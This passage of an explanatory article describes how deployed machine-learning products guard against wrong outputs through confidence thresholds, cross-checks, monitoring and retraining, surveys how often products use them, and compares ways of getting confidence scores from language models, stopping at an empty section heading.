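# Confidence thresholds, output checks and retraining as safeguards in deployed machine-learning products

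## What stands between a model's output and the user

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, translation apps and tools that sort hospital letters all contain such models. The model returns a label or a piece of text, called the raw output. The rest of the product may check or change this output before showing it to a person or acting on it.

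Better training reduces the number of wrong outputs but does not eliminate them, so the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component and assume that any prediction may be wrong. O'Reilly's handbook chapter *Build Safeguards for Models* compares safeguarding a model to fault tolerance in databases, where engineers assume that parts will fail and build the system to keep working when they do. A product can withhold outputs with low scores, check outputs against something other than the model, and retrain the model when its performance falls. However, *The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that 21 of the 30 open-source products it examined used raw outputs without further processing.

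### Why a model returns an answer when it has no basis for one

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 photographs taken in Korean emergency departments to build a classifier that distinguishes urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis (a bacterial infection). For each photograph, the network computes three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, one per condition. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1, and the share of the first condition is e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃). The condition with the largest share becomes the raw output, and that share often serves as the confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the output is right.

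Softmax can only divide its output among the three diseases, so even a photograph of a burn or a bus gets three shares that add up to 1, and the largest names one of the diseases. The shares also don't show how weak the evidence was. Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It gives the same shares for −8, −9 and −10, scores that might come from a photograph resembling none of the conditions. Lee and colleagues' classifier got 96 of 100 photographs from another hospital right, but this test could not expose the weakness because they had selected only photographs of patients with a confirmed diagnosis of one of the three conditions.

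*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a very common family of networks generally gives high scores to inputs far from the training data. These networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces. Far enough from the training data, only one piece is left, so the gaps between the network's output numbers usually keep widening with distance, and softmax pushes the largest share towards 1. The paper also offers a training method that lowers these scores for images.

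A language model's raw output is text, produced one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model outputs "I don't know" only where training has made those tokens likely. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

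Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of development. The first is the initial training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary, follows no pattern. In their simplified mathematical setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

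Later training corrects many of a model's errors. But developers choose between models largely by accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of those answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

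### One letter through a product

Hospital specialists sort referral letters from other doctors by urgency. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a 2026 review of language software for this task, describes manual sorting as slow, laborious and prone to differences in clinical judgment. In rheumatology, a consultant or senior registrar usually reads each letter, according to *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, a 2026 test of 23 language models on the task. The cases range from emergencies that threaten a patient's sight to conditions that can safely wait months.

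In this invented example, a service uses a model to sort 10,000 letters a day as urgent or routine, and 600 of the model's raw outputs are wrong. One letter concerns a 72-year-old with a new headache and pain on chewing, possible signs of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The letter is urgent, but the model returns "routine" with a score of 0.84.

The product first compares the output's confidence score with a threshold. It accepts outputs that score at or above the threshold and withholds the rest. For example, an output that scores between 0.80 and 0.95 is accepted if the threshold is 0.80 but withheld if it is 0.95. A threshold can catch only errors with low scores, so the product still accepts confident errors, which are wrong outputs that score at or above the threshold.

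The next safeguard is a cross-check, which tests the output against something other than the model's own score, such as a rule, a source document or a second model. Here a rule might stop every "routine" label on a letter that mentions both a new headache and jaw pain. It would stop this letter whether the score was 0.84 or 0.99. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train, where a pressure sensor in the door still detects a trapped passenger when the camera model has missed them. The sensor helps because it does not depend on the camera, whereas a second model trained on the same data as the first would tend to repeat its mistakes. Rules can also miss cases. If the doctor forgot to mention the jaw pain, this rule would not stop the letter.

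A fallback is what the product does instead when it withholds an output or retires a model. In this service, a nurse reads any letter that fails either the threshold or the rule. Those tests only mark the letter as doubtful, and the nurse can then find and correct the error. This helps the patient with the headache very little if the letter waits in a queue that nobody opens until Monday.

The next step, monitoring, examines many outputs together. Staff or software might notice that "routine" labels for one clinic's letters have doubled since yesterday, which no single letter would reveal. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, an engineering post from October 2025, describes software that tracks the spread of a model's scores and the share of missing values in its inputs, and raises an alert when they change. Monitoring can find errors that both earlier tests missed if there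 are enough of them to form a pattern or if people check a sample of accepted outputs. It usually finds the problem too late to help with the letters that revealed it.

The last step is retraining, in which developers train the model again on newer or better examples to correct recurring errors. Most classifiers return the same output for the same input, and a gap in the training data affects every letter of the same sort. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. A rule or a second sensor can compensate for a fault like that, but only a change to the model can remove it.

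### Coverage and accepted error rate

Two numbers describe a threshold's effect. Coverage is the share of outputs the product accepts. The accepted error rate, called selective risk in research papers, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the standard definitions in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Let g be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a withheld one, and ℓ be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Coverage is then E[g] and selective risk is E[ℓ·g] / E[g], where E is the average over all inputs.

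In the invented service, 7,000 of the day's letters score 0.95 or more, and 70 of these are wrong. Another 2,000 score at least 0.80 but less than 0.95, and 200 of these are wrong. The remaining 1,000 score below 0.80, and 330 of these are wrong.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Accepted letters | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 600 | 6% |
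| 0.80 | 9,000 | 90% | 270 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 7,000 | 70% | 70 | 1% |

The accepted error rate means little without the coverage, since a service could reach a rate of zero by accepting one letter a day and labelling it correctly. At a threshold of 0.95, the model had correctly labelled most of the withheld letters (2,470 of the 3,000 that nurses read). The accepted error rate also counts an urgent letter marked routine and a routine letter marked urgent equally, although the first error can do far more harm.

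The improvement down the table depends on the score's ranking ability, meaning that wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. If scores were unrelated to correctness, about 6% of accepted letters would be wrong at any threshold. Calibration, the agreement between scores and results, is a separate property from ranking ability.

Measured results can look much like the invented ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it got about 6.5% of them wrong. They then set a confidence threshold to keep the error rate on accepted images under 1% and tested it on about 5,000 held-out images. The network's answers passed the threshold for 78.6% of the images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. With a looser threshold, 93.2% passed and 3.8% of those were wrong.

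The skin classifier is a more worrying case. Its four errors scored 0.69, 0.73, 0.97 and 1.00. A threshold of 0.80 withholds six of the 100 photographs, including two of the errors, and leaves two wrong among 94, or about 2%, though that figure is very rough with so few photographs. The error at 1.00 is more troubling because no threshold on the score can separate it from the 83 correct predictions with the same recorded score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes how confident errors spread silently when a product automatically accepts an image classifier's confident predictions.

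### When the inputs or the right answers change

Each of these rates comes from a particular set of inputs and holds only for similar inputs. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs, or in the right answers to them, after the model was trained. In their survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) express the two cases as probabilities, with X for the inputs and Y for the right answers. Either P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same, or P(Y|X) itself changes.

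If the training photographs showed dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat belongs to the first case, because it looks different but "dog" is still the right answer. The survey's example of the second case is a fox shown to a model trained only on dogs and cats. The letter service could meet either. A new group of clinics might send referrals on a printed form that the training letters never included, or a new guideline might make a previously routine complaint urgent, even if the wording of the letters stays the same.

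The mismatch between training data and real use often has ordinary causes. A model that predicts electricity demand from past use and weather becomes less accurate as the climate changes and homes adopt renewable energy. Sometimes the mismatch exists from the start because of how people chose the training examples. Tamang and colleagues mention people who collect handwriting samples and discard the illegible characters, even though users will still write them.

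A fixed threshold does not protect against a change in the incoming letters. The product still accepts every output scoring 0.95 or more, but the error rate among those outputs can rise above 1% without any one letter looking odd. If the new letters score low, the product withholds more of them and the nurses will notice. If they score high, staff can detect the problem only by comparing outputs with correct answers or by monitoring the inputs for changes.

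### Seconds for an output, days or weeks for a model

Thresholds and most automatic cross-checks act on one output at a time, within seconds and usually before anyone sees it. Retraining changes the whole model and takes days or weeks, because people have to notice the problem, collect examples with right answers, train, test and release. Uber's machine-learning platform serves more than 15 million predictions a second at peak, from thousands of models, many of which its teams retrain daily or weekly. The company warns that even a small fault can have a wide effect within minutes, so its software automatically returns to the last good version if a new model's error rate or response time passes a set limit during release. This rollback is much faster than retraining, but it helps only when the older version is better.

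The invented letter service handles 70,000 letters a week. A threshold of 0.95 would cut the number of wrong labels reaching the clinics each week from 4,200 to 490, even if nothing about the letters changes. A service that relied on weekly retraining alone would therefore leave thousands of patients wrongly sorted before each new model arrived, and the new model would make errors too.

A threshold also cannot replace retraining, because holding back a wrong answer does not correct it. If another 1,000 letters a day from the clinics with the printed form scored below 0.95, the nurses would have to read 4,000 letters a day instead of 3,000 until someone trained the model on the new form.

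## How often products use these safeguards

Researchers have used two methods to estimate how often products use thresholds, cross-checks and retraining. Some read the code of open-source products and trace what happens to a model's output before it reaches the user. Others survey the people who build products. Reading code gives direct evidence but leaves out most commercial products, because companies keep their code private. Surveys can cover those products, but their results depend on who answers and how accurately people describe their own work.

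### Thirty open-source products

Nahar and colleagues needed a set of finished products to count how many used raw outputs. GitHub, the most popular site for sharing open-source code, holds a vast number of machine-learning projects, but most are code libraries, homework, demonstrations or research experiments. Only one of the top 500 search results for "machine learning" was a finished product for end users.

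The researchers therefore started with 430,902 recently updated GitHub projects that had more than 50 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and narrowed them down. They used keyword filters to remove tutorials, frameworks and abandoned projects, which left 300,508. Of these, 26,386 had code that builds a user interface, and 11,257 of those also showed signs of machine learning. The team inspected about 4,000 of the 11,257 by hand and ended up with 262 products.

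Studying one product in depth took 10 to 15 hours, so the researchers chose 30 products, ten each of mobile apps, desktop programs and web applications. Each group contains the two products with the most stars, the two with the most contributors, the one with the most code and five picked at random. The products range from the video-conferencing system Jitsi Meet to a program that analyses coffee grounds.

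Beyond the 21 products that use raw outputs, three discard predictions with confidence scores below a threshold: the news reader NewsBlur, the voice-command program Honkling and the teaching site Code.org. Another three offer to retrain the model if its performance is unsatisfactory. They are Jitsi Meet, the sheet-music reader Audiveris and NotionAI MyMind, an app for storing and tagging articles and images.

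Two products, Seek by iNaturalist and Subtitle Edit, do more. Seek identifies plants and animals from photographs. It runs one model locally and switches to a second, online model when the first model's confidence falls below a threshold, which makes it the fourth product that acts on a confidence score. Subtitle Edit, an editor for video subtitles, uses models to read text from images and translate it, and it runs extensive checks on the resulting text before showing it. The weather system AWIPS instead uses machine learning to check the results of a conventional service.

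These low counts partly reflect what the products do. Of the 30 products, 23 only display the prediction and let the user decide what to do with it, and two more ask the user to confirm an action. A hiker who gets an implausible plant name from an app can ignore it, so a missing threshold matters less in that app than in a product that acts by itself.

Only five products act automatically. Three of them offer retraining, and one, Honkling, checks confidence before it carries out a spoken command in a game. Nahar and colleagues conclude that products that act automatically are more likely to process predictions further, but five products are very little evidence for that.

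The count of three products with retraining is probably too low. In a separate count, Nahar and colleagues found that, of the 17 products whose developers had trained their own models, five let users retrain the model and three retrain it continually on fresh data. None of these eight is among the three named above, so as many as 11 of the 30 products have some way to retrain.

Monitoring is much rarer. Of the 30 products, only OpenBB Terminal, a program for investment research, collects data on its model in use, so even most of the teams that can retrain have no measurements to help them decide when to do so. Nahar and colleagues suspect that open-source developers avoid collecting data out of concern for users' privacy and lack central servers to collect it on. These reasons apply less to a hospital or bank that runs its own model.

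The paper advises against generalising statistically from its sample and recommends treating the study like one with 30 interviews. The products are also, according to the paper, more like the work of startups than that of large technology companies. A count like this one would therefore miss safeguards such as Uber's automatic return to an earlier model.

### Forty-five projects that automate decisions

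*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source projects in areas where errors can do more harm. The researchers took 16 keywords, such as "healthcare" and "autonomous driving", from the descriptions of high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and used them to find 12,523 Python projects on GitHub. They kept the 173 that rely on Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library for running models, and read their code by hand.

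In 45 of the 173, the model's output directly drives a decision. Healthcare accounts for 16 of these and autonomous driving for nine. The researchers classed 36 of the 45 as fully automated and nine as involving a person. DriveVLM, for instance, passes sensor data to a model that handles images and text, then uses the model's output to control the throttle and brakes without human approval. An AI medical assistant in the sample pauses after each image diagnosis until a health professional confirms or rejects it.

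Of these 45 projects, 40 process the model's output in some way before using it and five (11%) use it raw. Nahar and colleagues report a much higher share using raw outputs, 70%, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because "processing" covers several different things.

| Processing step | Count | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Output structuring | 13 | Puts the output into a format the program can use |
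| Output consistency | 11 | Tests the output against expert rules, such as a limit on acceleration |
| Auto-refiner | 9 | Evaluates the output and runs the model again to improve it |
| Multi-agent coordination | 9 | Selects an answer on which several models agree |
| Confidence threshold | 7 | Acts only on outputs that score above a set level |

Output structuring, the most common step, puts a model's output into a form that a program can use, but it doesn't check whether the output is correct. In the invented letter service, it might turn the sentence "This referral looks routine" into the label "routine". The program could then file the letter, but the patient with the headache would still be in the wrong queue.

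Some projects use more than one step, so the counts add up to 49 and give only a range for how many projects have a real check. Auto-refiners seem mostly meant to improve performance, since the paper's examples are a trading strategy that earns more and a drone route that saves time and energy. Excluding auto-refiners and output structuring removes at most 22 of the 40 projects, so at least 18 have a consistency rule, an agreement test or a threshold. Those three steps were counted 27 times in total, so at most 27 projects have one. The share with a real check is therefore between 40% and 60%.

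The comparable figure from Nahar and colleagues is five of 30 products (17%), made up of the three with thresholds plus Seek and Subtitle Edit. The difference in definitions explains much, but not all, of the apparent conflict.

The rest probably comes from the choice of projects. In a 2023 paper, Nahar and colleagues studied everyday products, most of which only display a prediction. Arshid and colleagues kept only projects whose output leads to a decision, in fields where a developer has more reason to add a check. Many of their projects also use language models such as GPT and Gemini, which produce free text that a program usually has to convert before it can act on it. They did not require a finished product with end users, so their sample can include research code that no patient or driver depends on.

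The two studies found similar rates of confidence threshold use, at most seven of the 45 projects (16%) and, if Seek counts, four of the 30 products (13%). Even where medical or driving decisions depend on a model's output, most of these developers did not use a confidence score to decide when to withhold it.

Projects also used human review less often than the models' providers require. Arshid and colleagues judged that 25 of the 45 projects may have broken the terms of use of a model they relied on. Fourteen of those 25 used OpenAI's GPT models, whose terms prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

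Both teams read code and did not measure how many errors the safeguards caught, so a threshold of 0.80 counts the same in these figures however many wrong outputs it stops.

### Searching the code for monitoring

Ben Amor (2026), in *The Specification, Detection, and Refactoring of Machine Learning Service Misuses*, used a program to scan 817 GitHub projects that use machine-learning services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The scan found no monitoring for data drift (distribution shift in incoming data) in 803 of them (98%), and no check for mismatches between training data and later data, such as a missing field, in 789 (97%).

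The scanner seems reliable. *MLmisFinder* (2026), the paper that presents it, compared the scanner's results with human judgments on 107 projects. The scanner found every case of missing drift monitoring and raised no false alarms.

However, the scan can only find monitoring that appears in the project's own code. It would miss monitoring that a company does with a separate service or through its cloud provider's settings. Ben Amor warns of this and adds that some projects use standard datasets that their developers do not expect to change.

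In an earlier part of the same thesis, two people examined 377 projects by hand and recorded missing drift monitoring in only about 50, or 13%. One likely reason this is so far below the scanner's 98% is that a human reader considers whether a project needs monitoring, whereas the scanner flags every project without it. The 98% is therefore best read as the share of projects with no visible monitoring code, which is larger than the share that lack monitoring they need.

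Ben Amor also surveyed 50 practitioners in the second half of 2024. About 26% said they had found drift monitoring missing in most of their projects, and another 58% in some. The figures for disabled automatic rollback were 20% and 60%. "Some" meant anything below three-quarters of projects, so it could include a person who had seen the problem once. When asked why such mistakes happen, 58% blamed a poor understanding of what the services can do, 50% a lack of documentation and 34% tight deadlines.

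### What companies and hospitals report

Monitoring rates are higher in surveys of companies than in open-source code. In the survey for *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), respondents estimated what share of their deployed projects had a monitored model. The average estimate was about 39%, but about a third of respondents put the share below 20%, and almost a fifth put it between 80% and 100%.

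The paper puts the average between 38.50% and 38.83%, a very narrow margin of error. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the answers they already had. Resampling cannot correct for people who never answered or for respondents who guessed.

US hospitals report much more monitoring. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, mostly to estimate patients' health risks, according to the federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of the hospitals using it monitored or evaluated it after introduction, 82% evaluated its accuracy, and 74% evaluated it for bias.

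The 79% and the 39% measure different things. The hospital figure is a percentage of institutions, so a hospital with ten models can be included even if it monitors only one. ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. Hospitals also face closer supervision than a typical software company, so their practices plausibly differ too.

In finance, the closest evidence is about human oversight. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. In 24% of those uses, the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. That is a fallback in the sense used here, though the survey does not record how often a person stepped in.

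Only 2% of the uses in finance were fully autonomous. Arshid and colleagues classed 36 of their 173 projects (21%) as fully autonomous, but they included systems that only give recommendations, on the grounds that bad advice can do serious harm in these fields. The finance figures may soon be out of date, since the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions a new survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

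### Checks on agents

Many newer products are agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as databases. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or on trial with users.

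Every survey question was optional, and only 31 respondents with such systems said how they checked outputs. Of these, 23 (74%) used human checking, 16 (52%) used a language model as a judge, and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 12 combined a model judge with human checking.

With only 31 answers, it is uncertain whether model judges are used more often than rules. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 68% for model judges and from 26% to 59% for rules. The answers also mix testing during development with checks in daily use, so the 74% does not mean that a person reads each output in three-quarters of these products.

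Among the teams interviewed, those that used a model judge had it give each response a confidence score. Their products sent low-scoring responses to experts, who also checked a random share of the high-scoring ones. A random check of accepted outputs, called an audit sample, can reveal errors that scored above the threshold. One of these teams had built an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers.

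Teams also limited what an agent could do. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agent could investigate faults in a computer system and write a report, but an engineer had to make any changes. Limits like these reduce the harm from a wrong output without testing whether it is wrong, so a count of thresholds and cross-checks would not include them.

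Retraining is less common in these products. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models as the provider supplied them and changed only the instructions. When these teams find a recurring error, they can rewrite the instructions, add a check or switch to another model, but they do not retrain. Switching can cause problems, though. One team kept older models running beside the new ones because an upgrade could break agents built around the earlier model's behaviour.

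Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments. They began with teams in their own professional network and recruited survey respondents partly at events about agents. Teams whose products had failed were less likely to take part, so the results may overstate how carefully companies in general check their agents.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found that more organisations record what their agents do than evaluate how well they do it. About 89% of respondents' organisations had some way to observe what their agents did, and 62% could inspect individual steps. Only 52% tested agents on prepared examples, and 37% evaluated outputs in live use.

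The figures were higher among respondents whose agents were in production, at 94% for observability and 45% for live evaluation. At least 49% of these organisations could therefore look up what an agent had done but did not evaluate its outputs in live use. If the invented letter service kept such records, staff could find the letter about the headache and its score of 0.84 after a complaint, but they could not tell from the record alone that the label was wrong.

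LangChain sells tools for building and observing agents, and people who already use such tools had more reason to answer its survey. Nearly half the respondents worked in companies with fewer than 100 people and 63% worked in technology, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals or public services.

### How teams find out that a model is wrong

In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners which problems they met most often with models in use. The most common answer, given by 19 of 30, was silent failure, in which the model returns a wrong output and nothing signals an error. Seventeen named inputs unlike the training data, a frequent cause of silent failure.

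Respondents most often discovered that a model was not working properly through user feedback, which 19 mentioned. Sixteen mentioned monitoring tools and seven mentioned system crashes. Some of those with tools said they still had to search for faults by hand or combine several tools to cover their needs.

When asked what a team should do if a model starts to behave abnormally, 21 of the 30 respondents chose retraining, 17 chose alerts and ten chose replacing the model. One suggested rolling back the recent change. These answers are recommendations, and several respondents may never have followed them in practice, since six said that they had no experience with machine learning in production.

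The survey is also small and selective. The researchers recruited through their contacts, social media and mailing lists. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished the questionnaire and 30 of those qualified. The researchers were testing interest in their own set of safeguards, which may have attracted people already worried about failures.

A separate survey of 91 practitioners, *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), likewise found that they often struggled with falling model performance after release. They asked for tools that create and install monitors automatically and for better support for monitoring performance.

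User feedback can reveal only the errors that users recognise. Someone dictating a message sees at once when the program has misheard a word. In the invented letter service, a clinic that receives an urgent letter marked "routine" may have no reason to complain until someone reads the letter or the patient gets worse.

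## Getting a confidence score that means something

A threshold needs a confidence score for each output. Developers can take this score from the model's own probabilities, ask the model to state it, measure how well repeated answers agree, or train a second model to predict which outputs are right. The same score, such as 0.95, can mean quite different things depending on the method.

### Where the score comes from

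A classifier's confidence score is usually its highest class probability, calculated with softmax. If a network computes the numbers 3, 1 and 0 for three classes, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts the first class with a score of 0.84. This score takes no extra computation because the network already calculates the probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens a language model wrote gives the probability of its whole answer. Longer answers then score lower just because they are longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers usually correct for length. One way is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities and take the exponential of the result, which gives both answers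 a score of 0.9.

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording was. A model may divide its probability between "routine" and "not urgent", so each phrase gets a low score even though the two mean the same thing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, caused by reasoning. If a model has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token probability of a final "C" is distorted because the model is mostly repeating itself.

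Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to each multiple-choice question asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a random guess among four options. Other researchers offer a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high" and convert the chosen phrase to a number. Either method adds a few tokens.

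The confidence scores that models state tend to be round numbers. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length. This limits the choice of threshold. If half the outputs have a stated confidence of 95%, the product has to accept all of that half or none of it.

A related method, P(True), is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and, according to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions. It needs one more short call to the model.

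A confidence score can also come from agreement among repeated answers. The product sends a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. If the invented letter service used a language model and got "routine" in eight runs out of ten, the score would be 0.8. This method suits models that generate text, because most classifiers return the same output every time.

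Free-text answers can match in meaning but differ in wording. Semantic entropy deals with this in three steps, which *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out. The product first collects several answers. A second model then judges whether each answer implies the other, and two answers join the same group if the implication holds in both directions. Finally, the product computes

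H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, H is about 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if they all differ, so a higher value means more uncertainty.

A model that returns the same wrong answer ten times also gets an H of 0, the most confident result possible. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combined semantic entropy with token probabilities to catch more errors, but consistent, confident errors remained hard to find. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them adds more.

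The last source is a verifier, a separately trained model that predicts whether an output is right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, trained small verifiers on the numbers inside a language model after it had written its last token. One version learned from answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong. Another learned, without marked answers, to predict whether a second answer to the same question would match the first. A verifier takes work to build but adds little computation to each output.

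### What a provider's interface allows

Many products reach a language model only through its provider's interface, which returns text and sometimes a few numbers.

| Score | Extra cost per output | Available through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | None | Only if the provider returns the class shares |
| Token probabilities | None | For some models |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Yes |
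| P(True) | One short call | Yes, but may need repeated calls |
| Agreement | Several full answers | Yes |
| Trained verifier | One run of a small model | Yes, if it works from the text |

Researchers disagree about how often providers return token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that access is often restricted, while *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) says closed models frequently return them. Availability depends on the model. Michael and colleagues obtained them from OpenAI's GPT-4o but not from its o3, and DeepSeek's were unusable. A product that relies on token probabilities may therefore lose its confidence score when it switches models.

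Without token probabilities, a product can still estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "True", as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does. Zollo and colleagues trained a verifier without the original model's internal numbers. They passed each question and answer through a small open model and used that model's numbers instead, with nearly the same results.

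### Calibration and ranking ability

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from results. The calculation sorts outputs into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share right in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 means that scores match results in every bin. The value depends on the choice of bins, and it does not show whether the scores are too high or too low.

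AUROC measures how well a confidence score ranks outputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every right output scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

Suppose the invented service labels ten letters. Five labels are right, all scored 0.99, and five are wrong, all scored 0.95. The average score is 0.97 but only half the labels are right, so the ECE is 0.47, which is very poor. But the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 would accept all the right labels and withhold all the wrong ones.

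For the reverse case, suppose the service gives every letter a score of 0.94. The ECE is 0 because 9,400 of its 10,000 daily labels are right. The AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold helps, because the product must accept all the letters or withhold them all.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average stated probability was 62%, but the model solved only nine, or 10%. The probabilities were badly calibrated (ECE 0.51) but had some ranking ability (AUROC 0.71).

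The ranking was still useful for choosing which problems to try. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). With only nine successes, though, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

A threshold depends mostly on how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. If a team has measured the error rate among accepted outputs at each possible threshold, it can use scores that are far too high, because only their order affects which outputs the product accepts. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example when a nurse uses the "84%" next to a label to decide whether to read the letter.

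### How the sources compare

Zollo and colleagues measured both properties for most of these scores. They used nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and five sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The figures are averages over 36 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
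| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement, 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Verifier trained on agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Verifier trained on marked answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |

Agreement among 100 sampled answers ranked answers best by a wide margin, but generating that many for each output is impractical for most products. The verifier trained on marked answers was the best calibrated and needed only one answer per output. Stated confidence did poorly on both ranking and calibration, even though the researchers used the best of ten prompt wordings.

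Other studies have found stated confidence better than token probabilities. Tian and colleagues reported this in 2023 for models trained to follow instructions, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). Michael and colleagues also found stated confidence slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Which works better seems to depend on the model and on how researchers calculate the token score, so a team has to test both on its own data.

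Asking a model to check its own answer gives equally variable results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared one such check, P(True), with token probabilities on five small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.56 with length-corrected token probabilities and 0.89 with P(True). When only the highest-scoring half of the answers was accepted, the error rate among them fell from 36% to 12%.

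On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.59 to 0.67. The smallest model, TinyLlama, fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones, and a threshold would have favoured the errors. Token probabilities without the length correction gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.74 on these questions, better than P(True) and without a second call to the model.

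Phalod also found cases where P(True) improved the ranking but worsened calibration. These results are evidence that self-checking needs testing, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works in a large model, because the models tested are much smaller than those in most current products.

### Temperature scaling

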